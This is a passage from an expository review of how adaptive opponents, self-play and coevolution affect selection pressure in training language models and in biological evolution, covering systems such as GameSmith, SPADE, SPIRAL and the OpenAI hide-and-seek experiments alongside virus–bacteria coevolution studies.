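Games of skill lose this property at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies plays heads and tails equally often. The learner then wins half its games whatever it does. The variance of its results is 0.25, the highest possible, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical results. Yet heads and tails earn the same on average, so the covariance between reward and score is zero. Hawks and Doves also earned the same on average in the balanced Hawk–Dove population.

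Individual updates continue even at an equilibrium. Suppose that in a group of eight games, the learner plays heads four times and wins three, then plays tails four times and wins one. GRPO would push it towards heads, half as hard as if it had won every game with heads and none with tails. The next group might push it back. These pushes average out to zero, so the learner only drifts randomly.

In the formula above, the standard deviation of the rewards is large at equilibrium, but the difference between the average scores of winning and losing attempts is due entirely to luck. The standard deviation is more accurately called a limit on the learning signal than the size of the signal, which is Bay and Yearick's term, because an update can be large and consist entirely of noise.

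In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same distinction in language models that learn from an unreliable checker. Selection for right answers depends on how much more often the checker passes right answers than wrong ones. If it passes 60% of both, the rewards have a variance of 0.24, almost the maximum, but selection for right answers is zero and the model drifts, which the researchers compare to genetic drift in a small population. They also trained a model with three billion parameters to write Python code while deliberately corrupting its marks. Accuracy improved when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

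Rad and colleagues show that, with a perfect checker, GRPO follows an equation much like the replicator equation. The chance of failure shrinks fastest when the model succeeds half the time, and about 127 times more slowly when it succeeds 99% of the time. A model therefore learns fastest against an evenly matched opponent, as long as it still has something to learn.

In self-play, an engineer can't tell from the win rate whether an agent is still improving. The rate stays near one half while the agent improves, after it reaches an equilibrium, and while it cycles through strategies. Exploitability and results against a fixed set of opponents are better guides.

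### GameSmith: new games against a real opponent

Two agents have little left to learn from a simple game once both play it well, even if they remain perfectly matched. One response is to keep the opponent and change the game, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do for language models in *GAMESMITH*. They report that earlier self-play work, including SPIRAL, relied on a handful of games written by people and identified the supply of new games as its main limitation.

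In GameSmith, one language model writes the rules of a new two-player zero-sum game, and another turns them into code within a template. The template fixes how the program awards wins and hides information, so a badly written game can't corrupt the reward. A model from a different family then codes the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. The system started with noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a negotiation game, and produced 26 new games. Varying the rules, size and notation of these 29 games produced 336 variants.

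The learner is first trained to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself. It then plays against a copy of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to the results. The algorithm compares each result with an estimate of what the model usually achieves in that game from that seat, because most of the games favour whoever moves first.

Qwen3-4B-Base started with an average score of 45.5% on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge. Imitation raised it to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so most of the gain came before the model faced an adapting opponent. Across the four models the researchers trained, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. When they estimated the usual result with SPIRAL's method instead of their own, two of the four models ended up slightly worse than before self-play, even though the games and the kind of opponent were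 the same.

These results show that self-play on many games can add something to imitation, but they don't isolate the effect of an adapting opponent, since none of the comparisons replaces it with a fixed one. The tests also measure how well skills transfer from the games to other problems, so a small gain on them is compatible with strong selection for playing the games well.

### Task-setters instead of opponents

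Other systems, such as Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPADE and INFUSER, keep difficulty in the useful range by training a model to set tasks. This proposer writes problems that a solver tries to answer. The two may be separate models or one model in two roles.

The proposer adapts to the solver, but it usually finishes writing a task before the solver starts, whereas a chess opponent responds to each move. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies task-setting agents as part of the environment because they neither compete nor collaborate with the solver within the same task. These systems are therefore much more useful for judging whether adaptation can sustain selection pressure than for judging whether competition does.

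In Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle leaves out a program, its input or its output, and a computer checks the solver's answer by running the code. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver makes eight attempts, a puzzle it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, and one it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the solver solves only occasionally, although the solver's results vary most on puzzles it solves half the time.

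Absolute Zero raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on maths and coding tests by about seven points, to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the score was 45.4, so rewarding the proposer for difficulty accounted for just 1.4 points of the gain. But both roles share the same parameters, so the proposer still changed whenever the solver learned, and the result isn't a clean comparison between an adaptive and a fixed task-setter.

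*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate copies of one model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them. While the solver is frozen, the proposer gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Then the proposer is frozen, and the solver trains on the harder questions. This method needs no outside source of correct answers. With it, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning.

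Like even matches, disagreement and middling success rates only measure variation in results, which may have nothing to do with learning. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *INFUSER* that a solver may fail half the time because a question is ambiguous or the proposer's own answer is wrong. Training on such a question might not help. Both INFUSER and SPADE try to measure whether the solver can improve as well as whether its results vary.

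In SPADE (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes complete interactive environments as the designer, such as puzzle games or simulated sets of office tools, and then acts in them as the solver. For each environment, the designer also writes a hint that may explain the key idea but not give the answer. Difficulty determines 60% of the designer's reward, and this part is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time. The other 40% depends on how much better the solver does with the hint. A coin-guessing game would score well on difficulty but earn nothing for the hint, because no general advice would help the solver guess.

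The largest model in the study, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 50.2 on eight tests before training and 58.3 after training on games from a designer that also continued to train. It reached only 53.0 when it trained on a fixed pool of games written by a stronger model, GPT-5.5. The designer's adaptation alone does not explain the gap of 5.3 points, because the designer also had a memory of earlier environments, which GPT-5.5 did not have. The adaptive designer did about as well as the fixed pool when it lacked either this memory (53.2) or the collection of documents from which both it and GPT-5.5 drew ideas (53.5).

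The documents mattered because a designer without them can stop producing new ideas. At one point, the version without documents wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Scores with the fixed pool peaked near step 175 of 400 and then declined, as one would expect if the learner had nothing left to learn from the tasks. The versions without memory or documents peaked earlier, near step 111, so adaptation alone didn't prevent the decline.

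The full system also missed its target most of the time. Late in training, the solver's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of the environments that the designer was supposed to supply. A learned task-setter has to find the right difficulty by trial and error, whereas symmetric self-play matches opponents evenly by default.

INFUSER goes further than SPADE by rewarding the proposer for the solver's expected improvement. The proposer writes questions and answers based on documents such as textbook chapters. For each question, the system calculates how training on it would change the solver's parameters. It compares that change with the direction that would raise the solver's score on a small set of trusted science questions, and the more closely the two match, the larger the proposer's reward. A question whose answers are marked at random may produce a large update, but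 its average reward would be small because the update would not tend to point in that direction.

Chen and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% over the original Qwen3-8B-Base on several difficult tests, including olympiad mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter proposer that adapted to the solver also led to better results in maths and coding than a frozen 32-billion-parameter one. The adaptive proposer earned its reward by helping the solver improve, so the advantage didn't depend on competition between them.

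## How one agent's improvement sets a new problem for the others

Rivals create useful problems for each other as a side effect of getting better, whereas a task-setting model needs a special reward to produce them. When a chess player masters a new opening, for example, everyone who faces it has to learn how to respond. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about how much of evolution works this way.

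### The Red Queen and the court jester

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen tried to explain why old groups in the fossil record seemed just as likely to die out as young ones. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, an online guide to palaeontology, gives his figures for brachiopods, shellfish that look like clams. Of 180 extinct families that lasted at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million. If the risk was constant, half of the remaining families died out about every 44 million years. Yet a family that had spent 200 million years adapting to stable surroundings should have been safer than a new one.

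Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. Faster foxes make life harder for rabbits even if the rabbits are as fast as ever. If the rabbits also become faster, both species have improved but neither is better off. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Similarly, an agent's win rate in self-play stays near one half however much the agent improves.

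The rival view is the court jester hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named in 1999. It holds that major evolutionary changes begin with changes in the physical world, such as a climate shift or an asteroid strike. These events are random with respect to the species they affect, and they change what works for many species at once. AI agents face comparable shocks, such as cheaper computing power or a developer's decision to train on different tasks. These would change the selection pressure on an agent even if it never met another.

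The fossil evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that other researchers have questioned the evidence for constant extinction, but agrees with Van Valen that conflict between organisms drives a great deal of evolution. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2017) finds that interactions with other species matter mainly when a group is at its peak, and the physical environment mainly when it dies out. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) is more sceptical. In its simple evolutionary game with three species, all three kept adapting in only a very small fraction of the possible outcomes.

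### Arms races and cycles

Species that keep adapting to each other don't necessarily keep getting better. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish escalation from fluctuating selection. Camellias and the weevils that feed on them are an example of escalation. A weevil has to bore through the wall of the fruit, so selection favours longer snouts in weevils and thicker walls in camellias. Both keep increasing until a further increase would do more harm than good, or until one species dies out.

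Selection fluctuates when a parasite can infect only hosts of a matching type. Parasites adapt to the most common hosts, which gives rare hosts an advantage. The rare hosts then become common, and the parasites adapt to them. The pressure never ends, but the same types keep coming back, as in rock–paper–scissors.

The same pair of species can switch from one pattern to the other. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) describes laboratory populations of bacteria and viruses that began with an arms race and later started to cycle, probably because resisting or infecting an ever wider range of opponents reduced their fitness too much.

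Hammond and colleagues single out the need to compete as a likely source of stronger selection, but Brockhurst and colleagues expect ordinary competition to weaken the selection between competitors over time. Species that compete for the same food tend to become different from each other, and so compete less. Lasting coevolution is more likely when one species lives off the other and the stakes are about equal. The stakes are often unequal between predators and prey, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox only misses a meal.

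Two companies' coding assistants might diverge in the same way. If one specialised in web pages and the other in scientific software, improving one would hardly affect the other. Players of a zero-sum game can't escape competition by specialising, so experiments with such games may overstate how long competition sustains selection pressure in other settings.

### How much partners amplify selection

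The Red Queen hypothesis doesn't give the size of the effect. Moore, Brodie and Wolf (1997), in *Interacting phenotypes and the evolutionary process*, introduced a model that does, for animals of one species whose behaviour affects one another. McGlothlin (2016), in *Social Effects*, uses the example of a bird that sings more intensely when it hears another bird sing. In the simplest version:

trait = own inclination + ψ × partner's trait

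The number ψ (psi) measures the strength of the influence. It is positive if partners become more alike and negative if they become less alike. An inclination is partly inherited and partly due to circumstances.

Suppose ψ is 0.5 and two unrelated birds each have an inclination of 10. Both sing at a strength of 20, because 20 is 10 plus half of 20. The effect of selection then has two parts:

- If one bird's inclination rises to 11, its song rises to 21.33 and its partner's to 20.67. The extra unit of inclination adds 1.33 units to the bird's own song, because the partner sings louder in reply and the bird responds to that. In general, the effect is 1/(1 − ψ²). Inherited differences therefore show up more strongly in the song, which gives selection more to work on.
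- If selection raises every bird's inclination to 11, all the songs rise to 22. The average song has gone up by 2 for one unit of inclination, or 1/(1 − ψ) in general, because every bird now also has a louder partner.

Multiplying the two gives the formula:

change in average trait = inherited variance × slope of fitness / ((1 − ψ)(1 − ψ²))

The slope is the same as in the Price equation, and the inherited variance is the variance of the inherited part of the inclination. If ψ is zero, the change is the inherited variance times the slope.

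| ψ | Change in inherited inclination | Effect of changed partners | Total change in trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | × 5.26 | × 0.53 | × 2.77 |
| −0.5 | × 1.33 | × 0.67 | × 0.89 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.33 | × 2 | × 2.67 |
| 0.9 | × 5.26 | × 10 | × 52.6 |

Positive influence always speeds up the change. Negative influence slows it by at most 16%, unless ψ is below about −0.62, where feedback makes the change faster than it would be without any influence. McGlothlin notes that there is no evidence for such negative values in nature.

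The slope of fitness is the same in every row, so a strong mutual influence amplifies the response to a given selection pressure without increasing the fitness benefit of singing louder. Selection accounts for only part of the response. At ψ = 0.5, it moves the inherited inclination 1.33 times as far as it would without the influence. The remaining factor of two comes from the birds' reaction to louder partners, and a bird that met a quiet partner would immediately lose part of that increase.

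If a bird sings more because its neighbour is loud, the neighbour may become louder still. Singing more in the cold creates no such feedback because it doesn't change the temperature. For this reason, *A neglected conceptual problem regarding phenotypic plasticity's role in adaptive evolution* predicts that responses to social surroundings affect the speed of evolution more than responses to physical ones.

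### When the partner's behaviour also affects fitness

The multiplier of 2.67 assumes that a bird's fitness depends only on its own song. In a contest it also depends on the rival's, which McGlothlin's fuller equation allows for. Suppose fitness depends only on how much louder a bird sings than its rival. At ψ = 0.5, the rival's reply cancels half of what the bird gains by singing louder. This weakens selection on the inherited inclination, which moves only two-thirds as far as it would if the birds ignored each other. The average song still changes 1.33 times as much as it would in that case, because the birds also sing louder in response to each other.

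Responding to a partner's behaviour can reverse the direction of selection on cooperation. If each unit of help lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the partner's by 3, selection removes helping among unrelated animals that ignore each other's behaviour. But if each animal adds half a unit of help for every unit its partner gives (ψ = 0.5), an animal whose inclination to help is one unit higher gives 1.33 more units of help and gets 0.67 more in return. It loses 1.33 units of fitness and gains 2, so helping spreads. McGlothlin describes this as reciprocity, since the help depends on what the partner does.

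Selection for one trait can also change a different trait in the individuals that respond to it. If birds sing louder at bigger neighbours and selection favours bigger birds, songs will become louder even if birds don't differ in their inherited inclination to sing. Soubki and colleagues found traits that hitchhiked on others within a single language model, whereas in this example one bird's size affects another bird's song.

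*Phenotypic and Evolutionary Consequences of Social Behaviours* (Trubenová and Hager, 2012) extends the model to show that groups can be more volatile than pairs. If each member of a group adds a fifth of every other member's aggression to its own, members of a group of three end up 1.67 times as aggressive as they would be alone. In a group of five they end up 5 times as aggressive, and with six the equation has no stable solution. In practice, something outside the model, such as exhaustion, would have to stop the growth. This escalation needs no selection, so if a group of AI agents becomes more aggressive, training isn't necessarily the cause.

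### How well biologists have measured ψ

Few researchers have measured ψ. Bailey and Desjonquères (2021), in *The Indirect Genetic Effect Interaction Coefficient ψ*, checked 463 articles that cited the 1997 model and found estimates of ψ in only 15. These contained 238 estimates for nine species: a flatworm, six arthropods and two fish. The estimates ranged from −1.14 to 2.00, although ψ is by definition between −1 and 1. About three-fifths were positive.

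Many of these estimates are also too high. When two animals influence each other, the similarity between them reflects influence in both directions, but a simple analysis attributes all of it to one animal. For cases where a trait affects the same trait in the partner, correcting this error lowers the average estimate from 0.45 to 0.28, which reduces the multiplier in the formula from about 2.3 to 1.5. Of 55 such estimates published after the paper that identified the problem, only six included the correction.

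The influence can also change over time. In one population of field crickets, ψ changed sign between two points in time, and burying beetles in a laboratory evolved different values within 22 generations. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how mutual influence works than for making forecasts about any particular species.

Experimenters could measure ψ more cleanly in AI agents because they can copy a model exactly, change one habit in its partner and record how much the model's behaviour changes. To predict the effect on training, they would also need to know how much of that response the next update reinforces.

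### The autocurriculum argument

The ψ model describes increases and decreases in an existing trait, but it doesn't explain where new skills come from. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question. It begins with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

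Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind argue that an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, and that people have to build those environments by hand. They call the difficulty of supplying enough training tasks the "problem problem". Their proposed solution is an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that arises because agents keep adapting to one another. They define a challenge as a change in how well one way of behaving does compared with others. A challenge can be an opportunity as well as a threat. For example, early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen, on which many later species came to depend.

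The argument depends on the difference between choosing a strategy and being able to carry it out. In rock–paper–scissors, a player can switch to paper immediately, but a football team that decides to play long passes must first learn to kick the ball accurately over a distance. When opponents change strategy in a game like football, the best reply may require a skill that the learner has never practised. Its old behaviour now brings less reward, so pursuing reward leads it to acquire the skill without any separate drive to explore.

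Leibo and colleagues don't expect this to continue in every game, because in some, like rock–paper–scissors, players only cycle through the same strategies. A learner can also fall back into old cycles by forgetting how to beat earlier opponents, so successful self-play systems usually train against a large, varied set of past versions. But forgetting is sometimes harmless. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered some standard corner sequences used by human experts and later dropped a few for new variations.

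The Go example shows the value of having an opponent more clearly than the value of having one that adapts. Even a white player with fixed habits would make the game much harder than the solitary version. That player would stop challenging the learner only once the learner found a reliable way to beat it, which could take a long time in a game as complex as Go.

Engineers had tried the idea in physical games before it had this name. In 2018 Trapit Bansal and colleagues used self-play to train simulated bodies to wrestle like sumo fighters and to shoot at a football goal. Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained teams to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional world built on the Quake video game engine. They trained the agents as a population and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the extra rewards that guided the agents between wins.

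### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI produced the best-known example of an autocurriculum in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Each game had one to three hiders and up to three seekers. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

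A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned any reward. After that, each hider earned 1 at every step when the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The only other incentive was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents gained nothing directly from touching a box or a ramp.

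The agents went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
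| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After surfing appeared |

These counts are approximate. When Baker and colleagues tested how the scale of training affected progress, the agents began locking ramps after 132 million games, or 34 hours of training.

The researchers had expected that stage to be the last, since it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. But the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, hold on and ride it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

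The order of the strategies is good evidence that one team's progress created new pressure on the other, since locking a ramp is useless until seekers know how to climb it. An opponent's improvement can also make a new skill valuable long before any agent discovers it. The hiders needed only about 10 million games to deal with ramps, perhaps because they already knew how to move and lock objects. The seekers then needed about 270 million to discover surfing. A way into the fort would have helped them throughout that time, but training can reinforce only behaviour that the agents sometimes try.

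The sequence also depended on the set-up. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared. When they cut the experience in each update to a quarter of the usual amount or less, training never reached the ramp-locking stage.

### What the hiders and seekers learned

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had gained broader abilities by giving them five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first trained alone, earning rewards for reaching situations they had rarely seen.

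The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the solitary explorers and the agents starting from scratch on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the solitary explorers at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although hiders had built forts in millions of games, the hide-and-seek agents learned this a little more slowly than the agents starting from scratch and ended up no better at it.

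Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. Strong selection for winning hide-and-seek produced elaborate behaviour but only a small advantage on other problems. The gains from self-play in GameSmith were also modest.

The experiment also did not separate the effect of having opponents from the effect of having opponents that learn, because neither comparison group played against a frozen team. The hiders might have learned to lock the ramps just as well against fixed seekers that already knew how to use them, but someone would have had to think of that skill and train the seekers in it first. The autocurriculum's clearest advantage was that nobody had to do this. It even produced box surfing, which surprised the people who had built the arena.

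### From arenas to language models

Baker and colleagues thought their arena would probably yield no more than the six strategies. Opponents can keep setting each other new problems only while their shared world has unexplored possibilities, so the "problem problem" returns once they have exhausted those possibilities.

More recent work with language models tries to enlarge that world during training. It includes GameSmith, SPADE and the other task-writing systems, as well as Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes programs that fight one another. Computer code and written rules allow far more variety than boxes and ramps, but they also make it harder to tell how much of an agent's progress comes from adapting rivals and how much from the growing supply of tasks.

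## Experiments that compare adaptive with fixed opponents

The most direct way to test whether an opponent's adaptation intensifies selection is to run the same learner twice, once against an opponent that can adapt and once against one that can't. Biologists can keep a virus's host fixed by giving each generation of the virus bacteria from the same frozen stock, and programmers can keep an opponent fixed by not updating it.

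An opponent that adapts gets stronger, but it also tends to give the learner more varied problems, and training runs against it may last longer or use more computing power. An equally strong and varied set of fixed opponents might have had the same effect.

### Viruses and bacteria

In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (2010), Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues tested the Red Queen hypothesis on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. Dennehy describes two treatments. In one, the researchers moved 1% of the mixed culture to a new flask every 48 hours, so both could evolve. In the other, they separated the virus from the bacteria at each transfer and gave it the original bacteria from a frozen stock.

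The virus's genome changed far faster when the bacteria could evolve too. The genes involved in infection changed fastest. Chance mutations would not concentrate in those genes, which suggests that selection caused the difference. Virus populations that coevolved with bacteria also diverged much more from one another.

Kashiwagi and Yomo (2011), in *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, ran a similar experiment with another virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Over about 165 generations, the virus that coevolved with its host acquired 7.5 mutations on average, 3.4 times as fast per generation as a virus that received fresh ancestral bacteria every day. Per day, however, the two viruses changed at nearly the same speed, because the virus with the unchanging host multiplied about a thousandfold each day and went through its generations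 in 18 days instead of 54.

The coevolved virus changed faster but became worse at multiplying on the original bacteria. It multiplied only about 3,000-fold on them, compared with 20,000-fold for its ancestor and 66,000-fold for a virus that had evolved with the unchanging host. It had adapted instead to the bacteria it evolved with, on which it multiplied 11-fold, compared with 2.4-fold for its ancestor.

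The bacteria changed too. After three hours, the ancestral virus had infected nearly all of the original bacteria but fewer than 0.1% of the evolved ones. The bacteria later began to grow about 20% faster. Two mutations spread through their population more quickly than mutations usually do when *E. coli* evolves alone.

The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* also reports that bacteria evolve faster with a virus than in isolation. *Bacterial predator-prey coevolution accelerates genome evolution and selects on virulence-associated prey defences* reports that predatory bacteria and their bacterial prey both changed genetically much faster together than alone. The coevolved prey did better than the control prey only when predators were present. Cooperation may also speed up evolution. *Synergistic coevolution accelerates genome evolution* found faster evolution in pairs of *E. coli* strains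 that supplied each other with amino acids.

In all of these comparisons, however, the control bacteria had no partner or opponent. The comparisons show that interaction speeds up evolution, but an opponent that stayed the same might have sped it up too. The experiments on viruses are better evidence for the effect of an opponent's adaptation because the virus had a host in both treatments.

### Programs that fight for memory

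Core War is a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a computer memory and try to make one another crash, often by overwriting their rivals' instructions. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. The language model proposes altered versions of a warrior, and a search algorithm keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type. The language model's parameters stay the same throughout.

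For the fixed comparison, the researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%, so most were specialized to defeat one particular opponent.

In the adaptive version, the first search is for a warrior that can beat a given starting warrior. The next is for one that can beat both the starting warrior and the first champion, and each new champion is added to the list of opponents. Kumar and colleagues did this from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. The average share of these that a champion could beat or tie, which they call its generality, rose from round to round. One warrior, which they chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied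 another 4%.

Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in their results against the human-written warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and detectable only by combining many runs. In Paterson's experiment, by contrast, coevolution made the virus populations more different. One possible reason is that each virus population had to adapt to the particular defences its own bacteria evolved. A Core War champion has to beat a series of opponents, which favours strategies that work against almost anything.

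The adaptive search had several advantages besides adaptation. The 96 full runs produced 1,920 collections of warriors, or 20 per run, which implies 20 rounds per run. If each round was as long as the static search, a full run took about 20 times as many steps as the static search. Each round also began with the champions of all earlier rounds. A fairer comparison would give the static search 20,000 steps and 20 different human-written opponents.

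Every opponent in this experiment is fixed during a search, but opponents adapt from one search to the next because each new champion is a response to those before it. Warriors became more general even when each new one faced only the latest champion, so the learner doesn't seem to need many opponents at once. It still met a series of different opponents over the whole run and could inherit code from all the earlier champions. Facing up to ten past champions instead of one reduced cycling, cutting the number of rock-paper-scissors triples by 77%.

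### Language models that play themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive opponents in training that changes a language model's parameters. Most of the comparison used Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which each player receives one card and decides whether to bet. In self-play, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both sides. In other runs, it played against a fixed opponent, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

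The researchers then tested the model on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. They also tried imitation, in which the model learned from games that a larger model had won, and ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Poker against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
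| Imitating winning poker games | 37.4 |
| Poker in self-play | 43.4 |
| Three games in self-play | 44.5 |
| Maths problems with known answers | 46.0 |

Self-play on one very simple game raised the average by 9.4 points, while training against either of two fixed opponents lowered it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fixed opponents stopped being useful once the model learned to exploit them. The model's win rate against Gemini, a fixed opponent, rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against a copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

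The win rates don't fit this explanation very well. At a win rate of 62.5%, the variance of the results is still 0.23, close to its maximum, so Gemini had not become too easy an opponent to provide a training signal. Gemini may instead have been too hard at the start, when the model won no games. Exploiting a weak opponent also wouldn't obviously make a model worse at maths than it was before training.

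Besides making the opponent adaptive, self-play also replaced a much stronger opponent with an equal one and let the model learn from both players' moves, which roughly doubled the training data from each game. A better control would use a frozen opponent about as strong as the learner and give the learner as many moves to learn from as self-play does.

The advantage of self-play over imitation is better supported. When the researchers repeated the training on three games with three different random seeds, self-play again averaged 44.5, with an uncertainty of 0.5, compared with 39.6 for imitation. Doubling the number of games used for imitation made almost no difference. But these checks did not cover training against fixed opponents, and self-play and imitation differ in training method as well as data source.

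An adapting opponent was not enough on its own. The successful version of SPIRAL compares each result with the usual result for that game and seat, as GameSmith does. When the model played against itself without this comparison, it gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in maths fell from 35% to 12%.

The last row of the table shows that a varied but unchanging set of tasks can work well. Training on 12,000 maths problems led to a slightly higher average than self-play on any of the games. This training had an advantage because most of the benchmarks are maths tests. Self-play, however, didn't need anyone to supply problems and answers. Combining the two methods, with the maths problems first and self-play second, raised the average to 47.9.

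### Adaptation or variety?

Diversity among opponents can intensify selection. In *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, Betts, Gray and colleagues found that bacteria evolved faster when they faced a more diverse community of viruses. Greater diversity also shifted evolution from cycles towards an arms race, because mutations that protected against many viruses at once spread through the bacteria. The viruses could evolve too, so the experiment shows that diversity adds to the effect of adaptation but doesn't show that diversity can replace adaptation.

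An early computing experiment came close to separating the two. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed series of steps. Each step compares the items in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim was to sort any list of 16 items in as few steps as possible. People had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

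Hillis started with 65,536 candidate networks spread over a grid, scored each on a random sample of lists and let the better half reproduce. The best correct network had 65 steps. Nearly all the networks soon passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. The population also tended to settle on a few imperfect designs that small changes couldn't improve.

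He then let the tests evolve. Each place on the grid held a network and a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and a set scored higher when the network failed to sort more of its lists. If a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread too. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the human record. Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with evolving tests continued to change after tens of thousands.

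Hillis didn't match the length of the runs. The searches without evolving tests lasted at most 5,000 generations, although each generation took more computation because it needed more tests. The figures of 65 and 61 are the best results from each method, and he gave no averages, so it's unclear how much luck contributed. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without letting them evolve, which might have shown whether variety was enough, but he described only the coevolving version in detail because it had given the most interesting results.

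In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell gave the adaptive and non-adaptive versions the same amount of testing, and varied the tests in the non-adaptive version. Their programs had to determine whether a string of 149 digits contained more zeros or more ones. Each program was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell holds one digit and repeatedly updates it based only on that digit and those of its three neighbours on each side. For a correct answer, every cell must end up with the majority digit.

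In one version, the strings evolved to make the programs fail. In the other, a computer generated new random strings every generation. Both versions tested 900 programs on nine strings each per generation for 5,000 generations, or about 40 million tests per run. Evolving strings led to a high-quality strategy in 86 of 100 runs, while random strings did so in only 2.

The less successful programs treated a long block of identical digits as a sign of what the rest of the string was like. Strings then evolved that defeated this shortcut, with a block of ones in a string that was mostly zeros, or the reverse. Programs that relied on the shortcut failed so often that better strategies could take over.

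A third version let the share of ones in each string evolve but filled in their positions at random. The tests could become harder but could no longer target a particular program's weakness. This version produced a high-quality strategy in 23 of 100 runs, so adapting the difficulty helped, and targeting weaknesses helped much more. However, in successful runs, the best programs correctly classified an average of 76% of a standard set of difficult random strings with targeting, and 80% without it. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the programs had specialised in unusually misleading strings.

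The random strings were varied, but many were easy because every proportion of ones was equally likely. A set designed by hand to get harder over time might have narrowed the gap.

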